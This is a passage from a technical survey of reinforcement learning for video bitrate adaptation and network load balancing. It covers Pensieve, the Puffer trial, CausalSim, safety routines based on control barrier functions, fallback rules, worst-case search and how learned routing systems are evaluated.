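- the seconds of video in the buffer;
- the number of segments left;
- the bitrate of the last segment.

Its output is a probability for each bitrate. The reward for segment n is

$$r_n = q(R_n) - \mu T_n - |q(R_n) - q(R_{n-1})|$$

where R is the bitrate, q(R) the quality a viewer gets from it, T the seconds of stalling during the download and μ the penalty per second. In the simplest version, q is the bitrate in megabits per second and μ is 4.3, so one second of stalling cancels a whole segment at the top bitrate of 4.3.

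Suppose the last segment was at 1.2 megabits per second. Another segment at 1.2 gets a reward of 1.2. A step up to 2.85 without a stall gets the same reward, because the 1.65 change in bitrate is subtracted from 2.85. The step up increases the total reward only through later segments, which get 2.85 each if the connection holds. With half a second of stalling, the reward for the step up falls to −0.95. The learner therefore has to take later rewards into account, as it did in QFlow.

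Pensieve uses an actor-critic method instead of Q-learning. The actor chooses the bitrate, and the critic estimates the value V(s) of each state, which is the total discounted reward to expect from there. After each choice, training computes

$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

and raises the probability of that choice if A is positive, or lowers it if A is negative. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 2, and values of 100 before the download and 101 after it, A is 2 + 99.99 − 100 = 1.99, so the choice was better than the critic expected. This resembles the Q-learning target, but with the value of the next state under the current policy in place of the highest Q-value. An extra term keeps the probabilities spread out early in training, so that the actor explores.

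All of this happened in a simulator. For each segment, it looked up the throughput in a recorded trace, divided the segment's size by that to get the download time, and updated the buffer. It could simulate 100 hours of viewing in ten minutes, and a full training run took about four hours. The traces came from American home broadband and from phones on Norwegian buses and trains. Mao and colleagues left out connections that averaged 6 megabits per second or more, where the top bitrate is nearly always right.

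On recordings not used in training, Pensieve's QoE was 12 to 25% higher than that of the best existing method. Pensieve also did best on three real connections: a mobile network, the Wi-Fi in a coffee shop and a link between Shanghai and Boston. But each method played a video of about three minutes only ten times per connection, which adds up to less than five hours for all three methods together.

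### The Puffer trial

Puffer streams six American television channels free of charge. Its server encodes each two-second segment in ten versions, from about 200 to 5,500 kilobits per second, and chooses the version for each viewer, whose browser buffers up to 15 seconds. Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, assigned every visit at random to one way of choosing, and the viewers did not know which one they had. They compared five:

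- BBA, a simple rule that allows larger segments when the buffer is fuller and sends the best-looking version within that limit;
- MPC-HM, which uses model predictive control, as ORL-SDN does, to plan the next five segments from the throughput of the last five;
- RobustMPC-HM, which does the same with more cautious predictions;
- Pensieve;
- Fugu, the researchers' own method, which plans like MPC-HM but uses a neural network to predict how long each version will take to arrive.

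The main trial ran for eight months in 2019. Yan and colleagues randomised 314,577 visits and set aside 69,941 that used different network settings or experimental methods. They then dropped every stream that played for less than four seconds. These made up more than half of the streams, probably because people were flipping through channels. The analysis covered 637,189 streams to 54,612 internet addresses, or 13.1 years of video.

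| Method | Time stalled | Picture quality (SSIM, dB) | Variation in quality (dB) | Average visit (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 | 0.74 | 33.6 |
| MPC-HM | 0.22% | 16.61 | 0.79 | 30.8 |
| BBA | 0.19% | 16.56 | 1.11 | 32.1 |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 | 1.05 | 31.6 |
| RobustMPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 | 0.98 | 31.0 |

The quality column shows SSIM in decibels, where 16.56 corresponds to about 0.978 on the usual scale that ends at 1. BBA had better picture quality than Pensieve and slightly more stalling, though the difference in stalling is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Earlier papers had often used BBA, a simple rule, as the weak baseline, but here only Fugu beat it on both stalling and quality.

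Fugu also learns, but it uses its neural network only to predict arrival times, and a conventional planner then picks the version. The network learns from Puffer's own download records, and each prediction can be compared with the actual time seconds later. Fugu's advantage depended on details of the predictor. Viewers spent five times as long stalled when the researchers replaced the range of possible arrival times with a single best guess, and stalling rose 2.5-fold when they replaced the neural network with a linear formula. Retraining every day brought no measurable benefit over using networks that were months old.

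Pensieve may have been at a disadvantage because it was trained on the original traces, whose speeds differed markedly from those of Puffer's viewers. The researchers had asked its designers for advice and trained six versions on those traces to find the best one. So in January 2020 they trained another version on traces from Puffer and ran it for a month. It did better than the original but was still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu. Pensieve also maximises bitrate, while the other four algorithms received the SSIM of every encoded version of the video. That difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because BBA also had a higher average bitrate than Pensieve.

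Yan and colleagues thought Pensieve could still work well where similar recorded videos play over a familiar set of networks. Their evidence comes from one server at a university, and they did not know whether the results would hold for a commercial service with servers close to its viewers.

### Why modest gains are hard to detect

Only 4% of the streams in the trial stalled, and a few of them account for much of the stalling. The streams that stalled did so for 28 seconds on average. At those rates, 10,000 streams contain about 1,800 hours of video and three hours of stalling. If one more viewer, on a failing connection, left the player open through half an hour of stalls, the share of time stalled would rise from 0.17% to 0.19%. That increase is as large as the difference between Pensieve and BBA in the table.

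Viewing time has the same kind of heavy tail, with rare values large enough to move the average. Viewers with Fugu stayed 5 to 9% longer than the others. The entire difference came from the 4% of visits that lasted more than three hours, and Yan and colleagues could not explain the difference.

To estimate the role of chance, the Puffer researchers repeatedly drew random samples of the recorded streams and measured how much the share of time spent stalled varied. Even with at least 2.5 years of video per method, the 95% confidence interval was between ±13% and ±21% of the measured value. An interval of ±15% around BBA's 0.19% would run from 0.16% to 0.22%, which includes Pensieve's 0.17%. With one year of video per method, even a 20% reduction in stalling would be undetectable. Earlier papers had claimed gains of 3 to 25% from experiments that lasted hours or days.

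Yan and colleagues estimated that it takes about two years of video to reliably distinguish two methods whose true performance differs by 15%. That may be too little for stalling, because if each method's figure has an uncertainty of ±13%, the difference between them has an uncertainty of about ±18%.

This also made it hard to train a reinforcement learner on Puffer's viewers. Such a learner improves by making small changes to its choices and measuring whether the reward changes. Puffer served about 60 streams at a time, so it took 12 days to collect two years of video. A thousand comparisons that each needed that much video would take 33 years.

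A large company has far more data. The researchers estimate that YouTube serves more than 60 million streams at any moment, or about two years of video every second. But when Pensieve's designers tested a similar scheme on 30 million streams at Facebook, the gain was small. An early version of the Puffer paper, by Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019), reports that bitrate rose by 1.6%, and the final version adds that any change in stalling was within the statistical noise. That is far below the earlier 12 to 25%, although that range is for a combined QoE score and not for bitrate alone.

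### What replaying a recording gets wrong

Pensieve's training has another problem that more data would not fix. The simulator replays recorded throughput as though any player on that connection would have had the same throughput, but it depends partly on what the player requested. After a pause, TCP may restart at a low rate and speed up gradually, so a small segment can finish before the connection reaches full speed.

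Mao and colleagues knew that a player's bitrate can affect the throughput it measures. They ran players with four fixed bitrates over an emulated link of 6 megabits per second, and the players with lower bitrates measured lower throughput. When they turned off TCP's slow-start restart on the server, all four measured about 6 megabits per second. Pensieve's simulator is accurate only with slow-start restart off. Even then, other effects remain, such as the time a download takes to reach its fair share of bandwidth when there is competing traffic.

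For example, a cautious player might download four-second segments encoded at 0.3 Mbps and measure a throughput of 3 Mbps, on a connection where larger segments would reach 5 Mbps. A researcher replays this recording to test a bolder method that requests segments encoded at 2.85 Mbps. Each segment is 11.4 megabits, so the simulated download takes 3.8 seconds and the buffer barely grows. On the real connection, the download would take 2.3 seconds and the buffer would gain 1.7 seconds per segment. The replay makes the bolder method look much riskier than it is.

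Replay can also change which method looks best. Yan and colleagues ran their methods in an emulator that replayed recorded American broadband traces. In the emulator, Pensieve stalled least and MPC-HM had the best picture quality. Nearly every method traded stalling against picture quality, unlike on the real site. The researchers also trained a version of Fugu in the emulator, and it did far worse than every other method on real viewers. The bias from replay is probably only part of the reason, since the recorded connections also differed from those of Puffer's viewers.

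### How CausalSim corrects for it

Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, separated the two causes of a recorded throughput. One is the player's choice a. The other is the hidden condition u of the connection, such as its capacity and the competing traffic, which the player cannot observe directly. The recorded throughput m is a function of both:

$$m = F(a, u)$$

If the program can work out u from the recording, it can hold u fixed, change a, and compute the throughput another player would have had.

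A randomised trial can measure how much the choice of bitrate matters, which a single recording cannot do because it shows the result of only one choice. Suppose there are only two bitrates, low and high, and throughput is a factor for the choice multiplied by u. Half the viewers, picked at random, always get the low bitrate and average 2 megabits per second. The other half always get the high one and average 3. Random assignment gives both halves the same mix of connections, so the difference must come from the choice, and the high bitrate's factor is 1.5 times the low one's. A viewer who recorded 4 megabits per second with the low bitrate would have recorded 6 with the high one. Without random assignment the calculation fails, because people with fast connections may have chosen the high bitrate.

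Real players use many bitrates, and throughput is not a simple product of the hidden condition and the chosen bitrate's effect, so CausalSim uses three neural networks. The first estimates the hidden condition from the recorded throughput and the chosen bitrate. The second predicts, from that estimate alone, which method the viewer was assigned. If it does better than chance, the estimate still contains information about the method's choices, so training adjusts the first network until the second does no better than chance. The third predicts the player's next state from the estimate and any new choice of bitrate.

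Alomar and colleagues tested CausalSim on 230,000 Puffer streams, all on slow connections and each using one of five bitrate-selection methods. For BBA and each of two versions of BOLA, another buffer-based rule, they hid the method's data, predicted its stalling from the recordings of the other four, and compared the prediction with the real figure. CausalSim's errors were 2 to 28%, compared with 49 to 68% for plain replay and 29 to 187% for a neural network trained without the correction. However, CausalSim ranked the two versions of BOLA, which perform almost alike, in the wrong order.

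The researchers then tested CausalSim's predictions on real viewers. The original BOLA had stalled 82% more than BBA on Puffer. They suspected poor settings and used CausalSim to try more than 150 variants of the two rules in two days. They picked a BOLA variant that plain replay predicted would stall 34% more than BBA, while CausalSim predicted that BBA would stall 58% more than the variant. On Puffer, BBA stalled 43% more than the variant, so plain replay had got the direction wrong. The researchers could deploy only one variant, and the intervals for picture quality were too wide to separate it from BBA.

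BOLA and BBA are fixed rules, so a better simulator improved a method that does not learn. Alomar and colleagues named reinforcement learning as a natural next use for the simulator, since a learner trained in a biased simulator will also learn its bias.

The correction works only if the player's choices leave the hidden condition unchanged. That assumption is reasonable for one viewer on a large shared link, but less so for two adaptive players on one home connection, where one player raising its bitrate can make the other lower its own. The assumption fails for routing, as Alomar and colleagues noted, because a new path has a different capacity and different competing traffic. If a controller moves a video from a 1 megabit per second path to a 4 megabit per second path, a recording from the first holds no information about the second, however well a program removes the effect of the player's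 choices.

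## Safe load balancing: limits on what a learned controller may do

A controller that learns on live traffic tests paths with real users' calls and videos. A bad choice harms those users, and the extra load delays other people's packets too, as Boyan and Littman warned for Q-routing. If the controller overloads a link, TCP senders slow down, video players lower their bitrates, and queues take seconds to empty, so its next measurements partly reflect its own mistake.

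Dinh, Pham and Leguay (2024), in *Towards Safe Load Balancing based on Control Barrier Functions*, trained two deep reinforcement learners in simulation to split a company's traffic between two networks. Both learners overloaded links early in training, and one caused a severe overload around episode 6,000 of about 7,800. At one decision per second, training would take more than 11 days on a live network, and users would experience the severe overload on about the ninth day.

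### Penalties in the reward

The simplest protection is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the learner breaks a limit. *Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning With the Aid of Partial Model* (2020), on energy-efficient video streaming, points out that a penalty ensures the limit only after learning has converged, because random exploration keeps breaking it until then. Someone also has to choose the size of the penalty, and if it is too small, the learner may still get more reward by overloading a link. Dinh and colleagues note that a load balancer rewarded only for low average delay can gain by congesting a link on purpose, since the traffic that the link rejects is left out of the average. QR-SDN's reward had the same flaw.

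Constrained methods adjust the penalty automatically, raising it while the learner breaks the limit too often. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes their guarantees as soft and adds that most learned traffic engineering overlooks safety. The guarantees are soft because they apply to averages. A link that runs at 90% of capacity nine times out of ten and at 120% the tenth time averages 93%, which would satisfy a 100% limit on average load.

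### The barrier condition

A control barrier function limits every single step. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, combined it with reinforcement learning for machines such as self-driving cars, which cannot afford to learn by crashing. The function h assigns a number to every state, and the state is safe if h is zero or more. For a network link, h can be the spare capacity, which is the limit minus the load. Each action must then satisfy

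$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t)$$

where η, between 0 and 1, is the share of the margin that one step may use up. At η = 0 the margin may never shrink. At η = 1 it only has to stay at or above zero. If the system starts in a safe state, the margin after t steps is at least (1 − η)ᵗ times the original one, so it never becomes negative.

The learner proposes an action, and a separate routine replaces it with the closest action that meets the condition:

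$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_a \lVert a - a_{\text{learner}} \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t)$$

Suppose a link has a limit of 8 megabits per second and carries 6, and η is 0.5. The margin is 2, and one step may use half of it, so the load may rise by at most 1. If the learner proposes a load of 9, the routine cuts it to 7, but it leaves a proposal of 6.5 unchanged. The table shows what happens if the learner keeps proposing 9.

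| Decision | Load before (Mbit/s) | Margin before | Highest load allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 7.75 |
| 4 | 7.75 | 0.25 | 7.875 |

The load approaches 8 gradually and never exceeds it. The gradual approach gives the learner a few steps to detect that the link is slowing before it is full.

A load balancer also has to move the traffic it takes off one link onto another. If the total is 11 megabits per second over two such links, a proposed split of 9 and 2 becomes 7 and 4. But if the second link carries 5 and the total jumps to 15, the condition allows at most 7 on the first link and 6.5 on the second. No split then satisfies it, even though the two links together could carry 16. For such cases, Cheng and colleagues allow violations but penalize them heavily, so the routine picks the action that violates the condition least.

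Dinh and colleagues adopted the idea of correcting actions but required only that no link exceed 100% of its capacity, which amounts to η = 1. In the example, they would cut the proposed 9 only to 8, and the total of 15 would fit as 8 and 7. Links this full can have long delays. Their simulator used the same queueing formula as Khanna and Zinky. With packets of 350 bytes, the delay on the link is 2.8 milliseconds at a load of 7 megabits per second and 28 milliseconds at 7.9, and it grows without limit as the load approaches 8. The safety routine would accept a load of 7.9, so keeping the delay low is left to the learner.

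### Splitting a company's traffic

The first study concerns a software-defined wide-area network (SD-WAN), which connects a company's sites over several rented networks. A headquarters and three branches each have a private line of 6 megabits per second and an internet line of 15. One flow runs in each direction between the headquarters and each branch, and each of these six flows can be split between the two networks in any proportion.

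The state is the traffic demand of the six flows, the action is the six splits, and the reward is

$$r = -0.8 \times \text{average delay} - 0.2 \times \text{highest link utilisation}$$

where the delay of a flow is that of its slower path. Dinh and colleagues used two actor-critic methods, PPO and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). DDPG learns Q-values from a replay memory, as a deep Q-network does, and trains an actor to output the splits.

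When a proposed split would overload a link, the safety routine generates 20,000 random variations of it, changing each ratio by at most 0.3. It keeps those with no overloaded link and takes the closest to the proposal. If it finds none, it takes the variation with the lowest peak utilisation. Dinh and colleagues compared three rules for choosing which flows to vary:

- any flow, at random;
- flows whose two paths differ in utilisation by more than 50 percentage points;
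- flows with a path above 100%.

All three greatly reduced the traffic rejected during training, but only the last eliminated it. The last acts directly on the flows that cause the overload, whereas the 50-point rule would not act on a flow with one path at 110% and the other at 70%.

Once trained, both PPO and DDPG kept every link below 100% utilization on 100 test samples even without the safety routine, so the routine's clear benefit in this study was during training. In testing, it made little difference to PPO, whose delays stayed close to the optimum computed by a solver. DDPG with the routine had many delay peaks at high demand, probably because its critic learned the value of only the corrected traffic splits, while its actor learned from the critic's estimates for uncorrected splits that the network had never carried.

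Searching for a safe split took more than 11 seconds on an ordinary processor, too slow for a controller that decides every second. On a graphics processor, the search took less than 0.1 seconds, and the full training run took about one day instead of 134.

### A larger network and a more realistic simulator

In *Safe Load Balancing in Software-Defined-Networking* (2024), Dinh, Pham and Leguay repeated the experiment on an 11-node version of the Abilene research backbone. Each of six flows had a fast path with little capacity and a slower path with more. They again used the simple simulator, then ns-3, a packet-level simulator that runs TCP and OpenFlow.

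In the simple simulator, the learners without the safety routine again lost traffic early in training, and DDPG's losses returned suddenly around step 200,000 of 300,000. With the routine, neither learner lost any traffic in training. The result in ns-3 was slightly weaker, because Dinh and colleagues report only that congestion was "hardly seen" during training.

They then compared the trained learners with conventional methods in ns-3 for 800 simulated seconds. With the routine, PPO had an average delay of 6.73 milliseconds and DDPG 6.97, slightly better than without it. Both also beat the strongest conventional methods, the solver and a split proportional to each path's capacity. The proportional split kept the links least full but sent most traffic over the slow paths. The solver sent too much traffic over the fast paths because its queueing formula did not match the simulated network.

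The routine was most useful when the network changed under the learner. Dinh and colleagues moved learners trained in the simple simulator to ns-3 without further training. Those with the routine had more stable rewards, lower delays and less crowded links than those without it. With further training in ns-3, the learners kept every link below 80% utilization while they adapted. DDPG was unstable for its first few hundred episodes because its replay memory still held experience from the simple simulator. PPO, which has no replay memory, did not have this problem. For a real deployment, this suggests doing most of the exploration in a simulator and only the final adjustment on live traffic, with the safety routine active.

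The routine raised PPO's time for 100 decisions from 0.39 to 7.97 seconds, and training time rose from less than an hour to about 13 hours. The solver needed 81 seconds for the same decisions. Dinh and colleagues count this tenfold difference in favour of learning, but they note that a commercial controller collects its statistics about every five minutes. A solver that takes 0.8 seconds per decision is fast enough for that. The better argument for learning here is that nobody has an accurate formula for the delay on a real network.

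### What the guarantee assumes

Dinh and colleagues describe their guarantee as hard, but they also call the corrected action "quasi-guaranteed to be safe" because the random search can miss a safe split. The search also changes a ratio by at most 0.3, so a safe split can be out of its reach. Suppose the only traffic is a single flow of 10 megabits per second, and the learner proposes to send all of it over the 6-megabit private line. At least 4 megabits per second have to move to the internet line, which has plenty of room, but the search can move only 3, leaving the private line at 117% of its capacity. If demand exceeds the total capacity, no split is safe and the controller would have to refuse traffic.

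The calculation also assumes that demand stays at its measured level until the next decision. A link with a limit of 8 megabits per second and a planned load of 7.8 is overloaded if traffic grows by 3%, which can easily happen in five minutes. The stricter condition would allow a planned load of 7, which leaves room for 14% growth. However, it lets the load rise to 8 over several steps, so only a lower limit, such as 80% of the capacity, provides a lasting reserve.

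Measured demand can also be too low from the start, because TCP senders on a congested path have already slowed down. They speed up when the controller gives them more bandwidth, so the routine would approve a split for 7 megabits per second of traffic that then rises to 9.

The routine also needs correct link capacities. If an internet line sold as 15 megabits per second delivers only 10 in the evening, the routine treats a load of 12 as 80% of capacity when the line is in fact overloaded. The measurements that would reveal the overload may be missing, because full queues also drop probes, as in QR-SDN.

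Finally, the routine enforces only the limits its designer wrote into it. Link load is easy to predict because it is the sum of the traffic assigned to the link. Delay, loss and stalls have no such formula, and Dinh and colleagues left limits on them to future work.

### Limits on delay and loss

In *Safety-Aware Multi-Class QoS Control in SD-WAN via Ensemble-Based Neural CBFs* (2026), Bista, Singh and colleagues limit delay and loss by learning to predict them. Voice calls may have at most 40 milliseconds of delay and 1% loss, and video at most 60 milliseconds and 3%. Other traffic has no hard limits. Every second, the controller splits each kind of traffic between a private line and an internet path.

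Five neural networks, trained on recorded data, predict the delay and loss that a proposed split would cause. Where they disagree, the safety routine adds part of their disagreement to the prediction, twice as much at high load as at medium load. If the result breaks a limit, the routine searches for a nearby split that protects voice first and video second. As before, every predicted margin must stay at or above zero. Bista and colleagues make no formal claim of safety, since the predictions can be wrong.

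Bista and colleagues ran the system in ns-3 at two load levels. The table shows how often voice and video stayed within their limits after training. They also reported a compliance rate for other traffic, but gave no delay or loss threshold for it.

| Load | Safety routine | Voice | Video | Voice and video together | Other traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | yes | 99.8% | 95.4% | 95.3% | 41.5% |
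| Medium | no | 93.6% | 93.4% | 88.3% | 96.5% |
| High | yes | 90.2% | 79.0% | 73.5% | 54.9% |
| High | no | 85.1% | 73.6% | 63.2% | 52.2% |

The routine helped most during training at high load, when voice and video both met their limits 57.1% of the time, compared with 26.4% without it. At medium load, however, it made service much worse for other traffic. Few operators would call the controller safe, because even with the routine, voice or video broke a limit more than a quarter of the time at high load.

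The result also depended heavily on the settings, and a poor choice could make service worse than having no safety routine. With one predicting network instead of five, voice and video met their limits together only 60.6% of the time at high load, slightly less than with no routine. The figure was 42% with a coarser search and 81.6% with a finer one.

Bista and colleagues credit much of the gain to training on the corrected splits, which taught the learner to propose safer ones. The routine's interventions fell from about 35% of decisions early in training to about 15% at the end. But Dinh and colleagues also stored the corrected splits, and their DDPG learner still had delay peaks. Bista and colleagues also penalized their learner for breaking limits, which may explain part of the difference.

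### Falling back to a conventional rule

A learned controller can make poor choices without breaking any limit, typically when conditions differ from those in its training. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had Pensieve hand over to a simple buffer-based rule in such cases. They compared three warning signs:

- the recent throughput looks unlike anything in the training data;
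- five copies of Pensieve, trained from different random starting weights, disagree about the bitrate;
- five separately trained critics disagree about the value of the current state.

The sign had to persist over several decisions so that a single odd measurement would not trigger the switch. In the throughput test, it had to appear three times in a row.

Rotman and colleagues used two sets of recordings from mobile networks and four sets of artificial ones. When training and test data came from the same set, plain Pensieve did best, the versions with a fallback came next and the buffer rule came last. The fallback lowered performance here because it sometimes triggered by mistake. The researchers set the thresholds so that this drop was the same for all three signs.

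They then tested all 30 combinations in which the training and test sets differed. Without a fallback, Pensieve usually did worse than the buffer rule and sometimes worse than choosing bitrates at random. All three fallbacks improved its average, median and worst results. The throughput sign gave the best average and the best worst case. Disagreement between critics gave the highest peak results, because it let Pensieve continue in unfamiliar conditions that it happened to handle well. Disagreement between copies of Pensieve worked poorly as a sign, and the average was still below that of random choice. This was probably because the copies had learned different but equally good policies, so they disagreed even in familiar conditions and the threshold had to be loose.

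The throughput test also needed the least computation. It trained in under eight seconds and took half a millisecond per decision, whereas each extra copy of Pensieve took about eight hours to train.

A routing controller could use the same method, but falling back to shortest-path routing under heavy load would worsen the congestion, since shortest-path routing overloaded the fast path in QR-SDN's example. Splitting traffic in proportion to capacity is a safer fallback, and it left the links least full in Dinh and colleagues' tests. The controller would also react late, because three warnings in a row take at least ten minutes when measurements come every five minutes.

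### Verification and the search for worst cases

Formal verification can prove that a learned controller obeys a stated rule for every input in a given range, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. The verifier treats the learned policy as a set of equations and tries to find an input in that range that breaks the rule, or to prove that none exists.

Suppose the demand T can be anything up to 12 megabits per second, and a policy sends a share of 0.5 + 0.05 × (T − 8) of it over a link with a capacity of 8 megabits per second. At a demand of 11, the share is 0.65 and the load is 7.15, so tests up to 11 would show no overload. At 12, the share is 0.7 and the load is 8.4. A verifier would find this overload even if no recorded traffic had reached 12.

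Real policies are much harder to check than this one. Dinh and colleagues' neural networks have three layers of 1,024 neurons, and a controller's actions also change the inputs it gets next. He, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, consider it intractable to verify Sage, a learned replacement for TCP's congestion control. The verifier would need equations for the neural network, the operating system's packet timing, the queues and the changing link over hundreds of round trips. They note that existing tools such as whiRL and MetaOpt work on simplified models.

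Their own system, ReGuard, instead uses a second learner that controls the simulated network and receives a reward for finding conditions in which the controller does badly while a conventional method does well. If the link fails completely, every method does badly and the second learner receives no reward, so the search focuses on failures that the controller could have avoided.

He and colleagues applied ReGuard to Pensieve, Sage and the learned load balancer Park, which assigns jobs to servers. They found conditions in which each performed 43 to 64% worse than a conventional method. In one case, Park sent 97.3% of the small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle.

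ReGuard then compares the controller's choices with those of the better method and turns the differences into simple rules. One rule for Park flags a small job as risky when a certain slow server is backed up and a certain fast one has room. Other rules let the job use the fast servers again. When no rule applies, the learned controller acts as before. The first set of rules closed 79 to 85% of the gap, and performance in normal conditions improved slightly. Retraining on the bad cases made Sage and Park much worse in normal conditions, probably because the same weights handle all situations.

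Each failure that ReGuard finds proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but ReGuard may miss worse failures. A verifier instead proves a limit on how bad the worst case can be.

### Changing rules on many switches at once

Even a safe routing decision can cause trouble while the controller puts it into effect, because switches do not all change their rules at the same moment. A packet can follow an old rule at one switch and a new rule at the next, and so reach a dead end or travel in a circle. QR-SDN avoided most of these problems by changing rules in a fixed order. Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues (2012) gave a general solution in *Abstractions for Network Update*, called per-packet consistency, in which every packet follows either the old rules or the new rules along its whole path.

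The controller achieves this with version numbers:

1. It installs the new rules inside the network, where they match only packets marked with version 2. Packets still carry version 1 and follow the old rules.
2. It tells the switches at the edge to mark incoming packets with version 2.
3. It waits until the last version 1 packets have left and then deletes the old rules.

Switches must temporarily hold both sets of rules, which takes up table space. The wait in step 3 would also have prevented any packet loss caused by QR-SDN deleting old rules too early.

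Consistent rules do not prevent overload during a change. Suppose two paths can each carry 8 megabits per second, with a flow of 5 on the first and a flow of 6 on the second, and the controller swaps them. Both paths are within capacity before and after the swap. But the flows enter the network at different switches, so one may move before the other. If the flow of 5 moves first, the second path briefly receives 11. A barrier function that checks only the planned result would approve the swap. The learner may then measure the delay from this brief overload and attribute it to the new arrangement, even though that arrangement is good, so the controller should wait for the queues to empty before it measures.

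### Falsified measurements

All these protections depend on accurate measurements. If a link carries 7.5 of its 8 megabits per second but a faulty or compromised switch reports 5, the learner may send more traffic there, and a barrier function using that figure would allow up to 3 megabits per second more. The fallback rule might not trigger either, because 5 is a normal load.

*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018) studied how false data affects a learner during training. The learners defended an emulated network of 32 nodes against an intruder, rather than routing traffic, by isolating and repairing nodes through the controller. Without false data, a Double DQN saved 21 nodes and an actor-critic saved 20.

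Reversing the sign of up to 5% of the rewards made training take longer, but the learners still found the best actions. False states did much more harm. Misreporting two nodes at each step, one healthy and one compromised, cut the average number of nodes saved to 3.3 for the Double DQN and 4.9 for the actor-critic learner. When the attacker had to misreport the same few nodes every time, the damage was smaller, but the learners still saved fewer than half as many nodes as they did without false data. The attacks worked almost as well when the attacker had no access to the learner's neural network.

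Han and colleagues tried a form of adversarial training as a defence. Whenever the learner deliberately chose an action and received a positive reward, they raised that reward by 5%, which made it harder for false states to steer the learner away from good actions. This made training much less vulnerable, but they tested it only on the Double DQN, against one type of attack, and not against an attacker who knew about the defence.

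A routing controller can also compare the reports from the switches at both ends of a link, because they count the same traffic. If one switch reports sending 7.5 megabits per second into a link and the next reports receiving 5, either the link is losing a third of its traffic or one of the reports is wrong. Either way, the controller should stop adding traffic to the link and leave the measurement out of training until the cause is clear. The check fails if an attacker controls both switches.

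## How learned routing is tested, and what the tests leave out

Nearly every learned controller, from Q-routing to safe load balancing, beat the methods its designers compared it with. But the designers chose different networks, traffic and baselines, so a 50% gain in one test can mean less than a 5% gain in another. The table lists those choices for eight routing systems and two systems for video players. It counts exploration as included if the published results cover the time when the learner was still trying bad options.

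| System | Network | Traffic | Setting | Compared with | Repeated runs | Exploration included | Failures tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-routing | 36 to 128 nodes | synthetic | simulation | shortest paths | 19 per load | no | cut links, no figures |
| QAR | 25 switches | synthetic | simulation | Q-learning | unclear | as episodes needed | no |
| QR-SDN | 4 switches | synthetic | emulation | shortest paths | 20 | yes | no |
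| DRSIR | 23 and 48 switches | measured demand and synthetic | emulation | Dijkstra on current measurements, RSIR | unclear | none on live traffic | rerouting time only |
| Al Jameel and colleagues | 12 to 36 switches | one film, synthetic background | emulation | OSPF | unclear | none on live traffic | no |
| Al-Jawad and colleagues, 2021 | 7 to 25 switches | synthetic | emulation | four fixed algorithms | 5 | no | no |
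| Rego and colleagues | 8 switches | one video | emulation | taking no action | one per setting | yes | one collapsed switch |
| Dinh and colleagues | 4 sites, then 11 nodes | synthetic | simulation | solver, fixed splits | unclear | reported separately | no |
| QFlow | one access point, six players | YouTube | laboratory testbed | one queue, three simple rules | unclear | no | no |
| Pensieve on Puffer | public website | real viewers | live service | four other methods | randomised visits | no | whatever occurred |

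None of the eight routing systems carried ordinary users' traffic. Several results also exclude the learning period. Al-Jawad and colleagues, for example, measured their learner only after its 25 hours of training. If an operator installed an untrained copy, viewers would experience its performance during those 25 hours.

### Baselines

The largest gain in the table was measured against the weakest baseline. Rego and colleagues overloaded one switch on a video's path until the switch collapsed. They reported that the video averaged 412 kilobits per second when the controller left it on that path. With the learner, the controller moved the video to another path, and the average rose 19-fold to 7.83 megabits per second.

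The starting values in the Q-table almost determined that result. They were 6 for giving the video a priority queue, 3 for switching to a backup line and 1 for every other action. The controller always took the action with the highest value, so it tried the priority queue first, which could not help. After a fixed wait of 40 seconds in a two-minute video, it replaced the 6 with the reward it had measured, leaving the backup line with the highest value. If the video received about 0.4 megabits per second during the wait, it must have averaged about 11.5 afterwards. A fixed rule that switched to the backup line at the first alarm would then have averaged nearly 50% more than the controller did.

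Rego and colleagues also tried waits from 10 to 80 seconds, with one transmission for each. Average bandwidth was 9.6 megabits per second with a 10-second wait and 13.2 with a 20-second wait, although the shorter wait should have done better. The difference is probably due to chance, and without repeated runs nobody can tell how much of the other differences is as well.

Most designers compared their systems with shortest-path routing, which is a better baseline than doing nothing but still a weak one. Suppose many small flows totaling 5.6 megabits per second cross QR-SDN's two paths, which can carry 3 and 4. Shortest-path routing puts all the traffic on the first path and overloads it. Equal-cost multipath routing, which many networks already use, splits flows evenly over paths of equal length. If these two paths are equally long, it would put about 2.8 megabits per second on each, which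 both can carry.

| Method | First path (Mbit/s) | Second path (Mbit/s) | Busiest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 5.6 | 0 | 187% |
| Equal split | 2.8 | 2.8 | 93% |
| Best split | 2.4 | 3.2 | 80% |

A learner that brought the load on the busiest path to 85% would have cut that load by 55% compared with shortest-path routing and by 9% compared with the equal split. The load would still be 6% higher than with the best split, which a standard calculation finds without learning.

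That calculation is a linear programme, and network engineers call the general task traffic engineering. For each demand d, such as all traffic from one city to another, it picks the share x of the traffic T that goes over each available path p. It minimises U, the utilisation of the busiest link:

$$\min U \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{d}\sum_{p \ni e} T_d\,x_{d,p} \le U c_e \ \text{ for every link } e, \qquad \sum_p x_{d,p} = 1, \qquad x_{d,p} \ge 0$$

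Here c is the capacity of a link, and the inner sum covers the paths that use it. No other split of the same traffic over the same paths gives a lower U, so researchers can score any method by dividing its busiest link's utilisation by the optimal U. A score of 1.1 means the method is 10% above the optimum.

A live controller cannot reliably reach this optimum because demand changes between decisions. If demand grows by 25%, the best split in the example fills both paths. Learned methods could help by allowing for bursts in advance.

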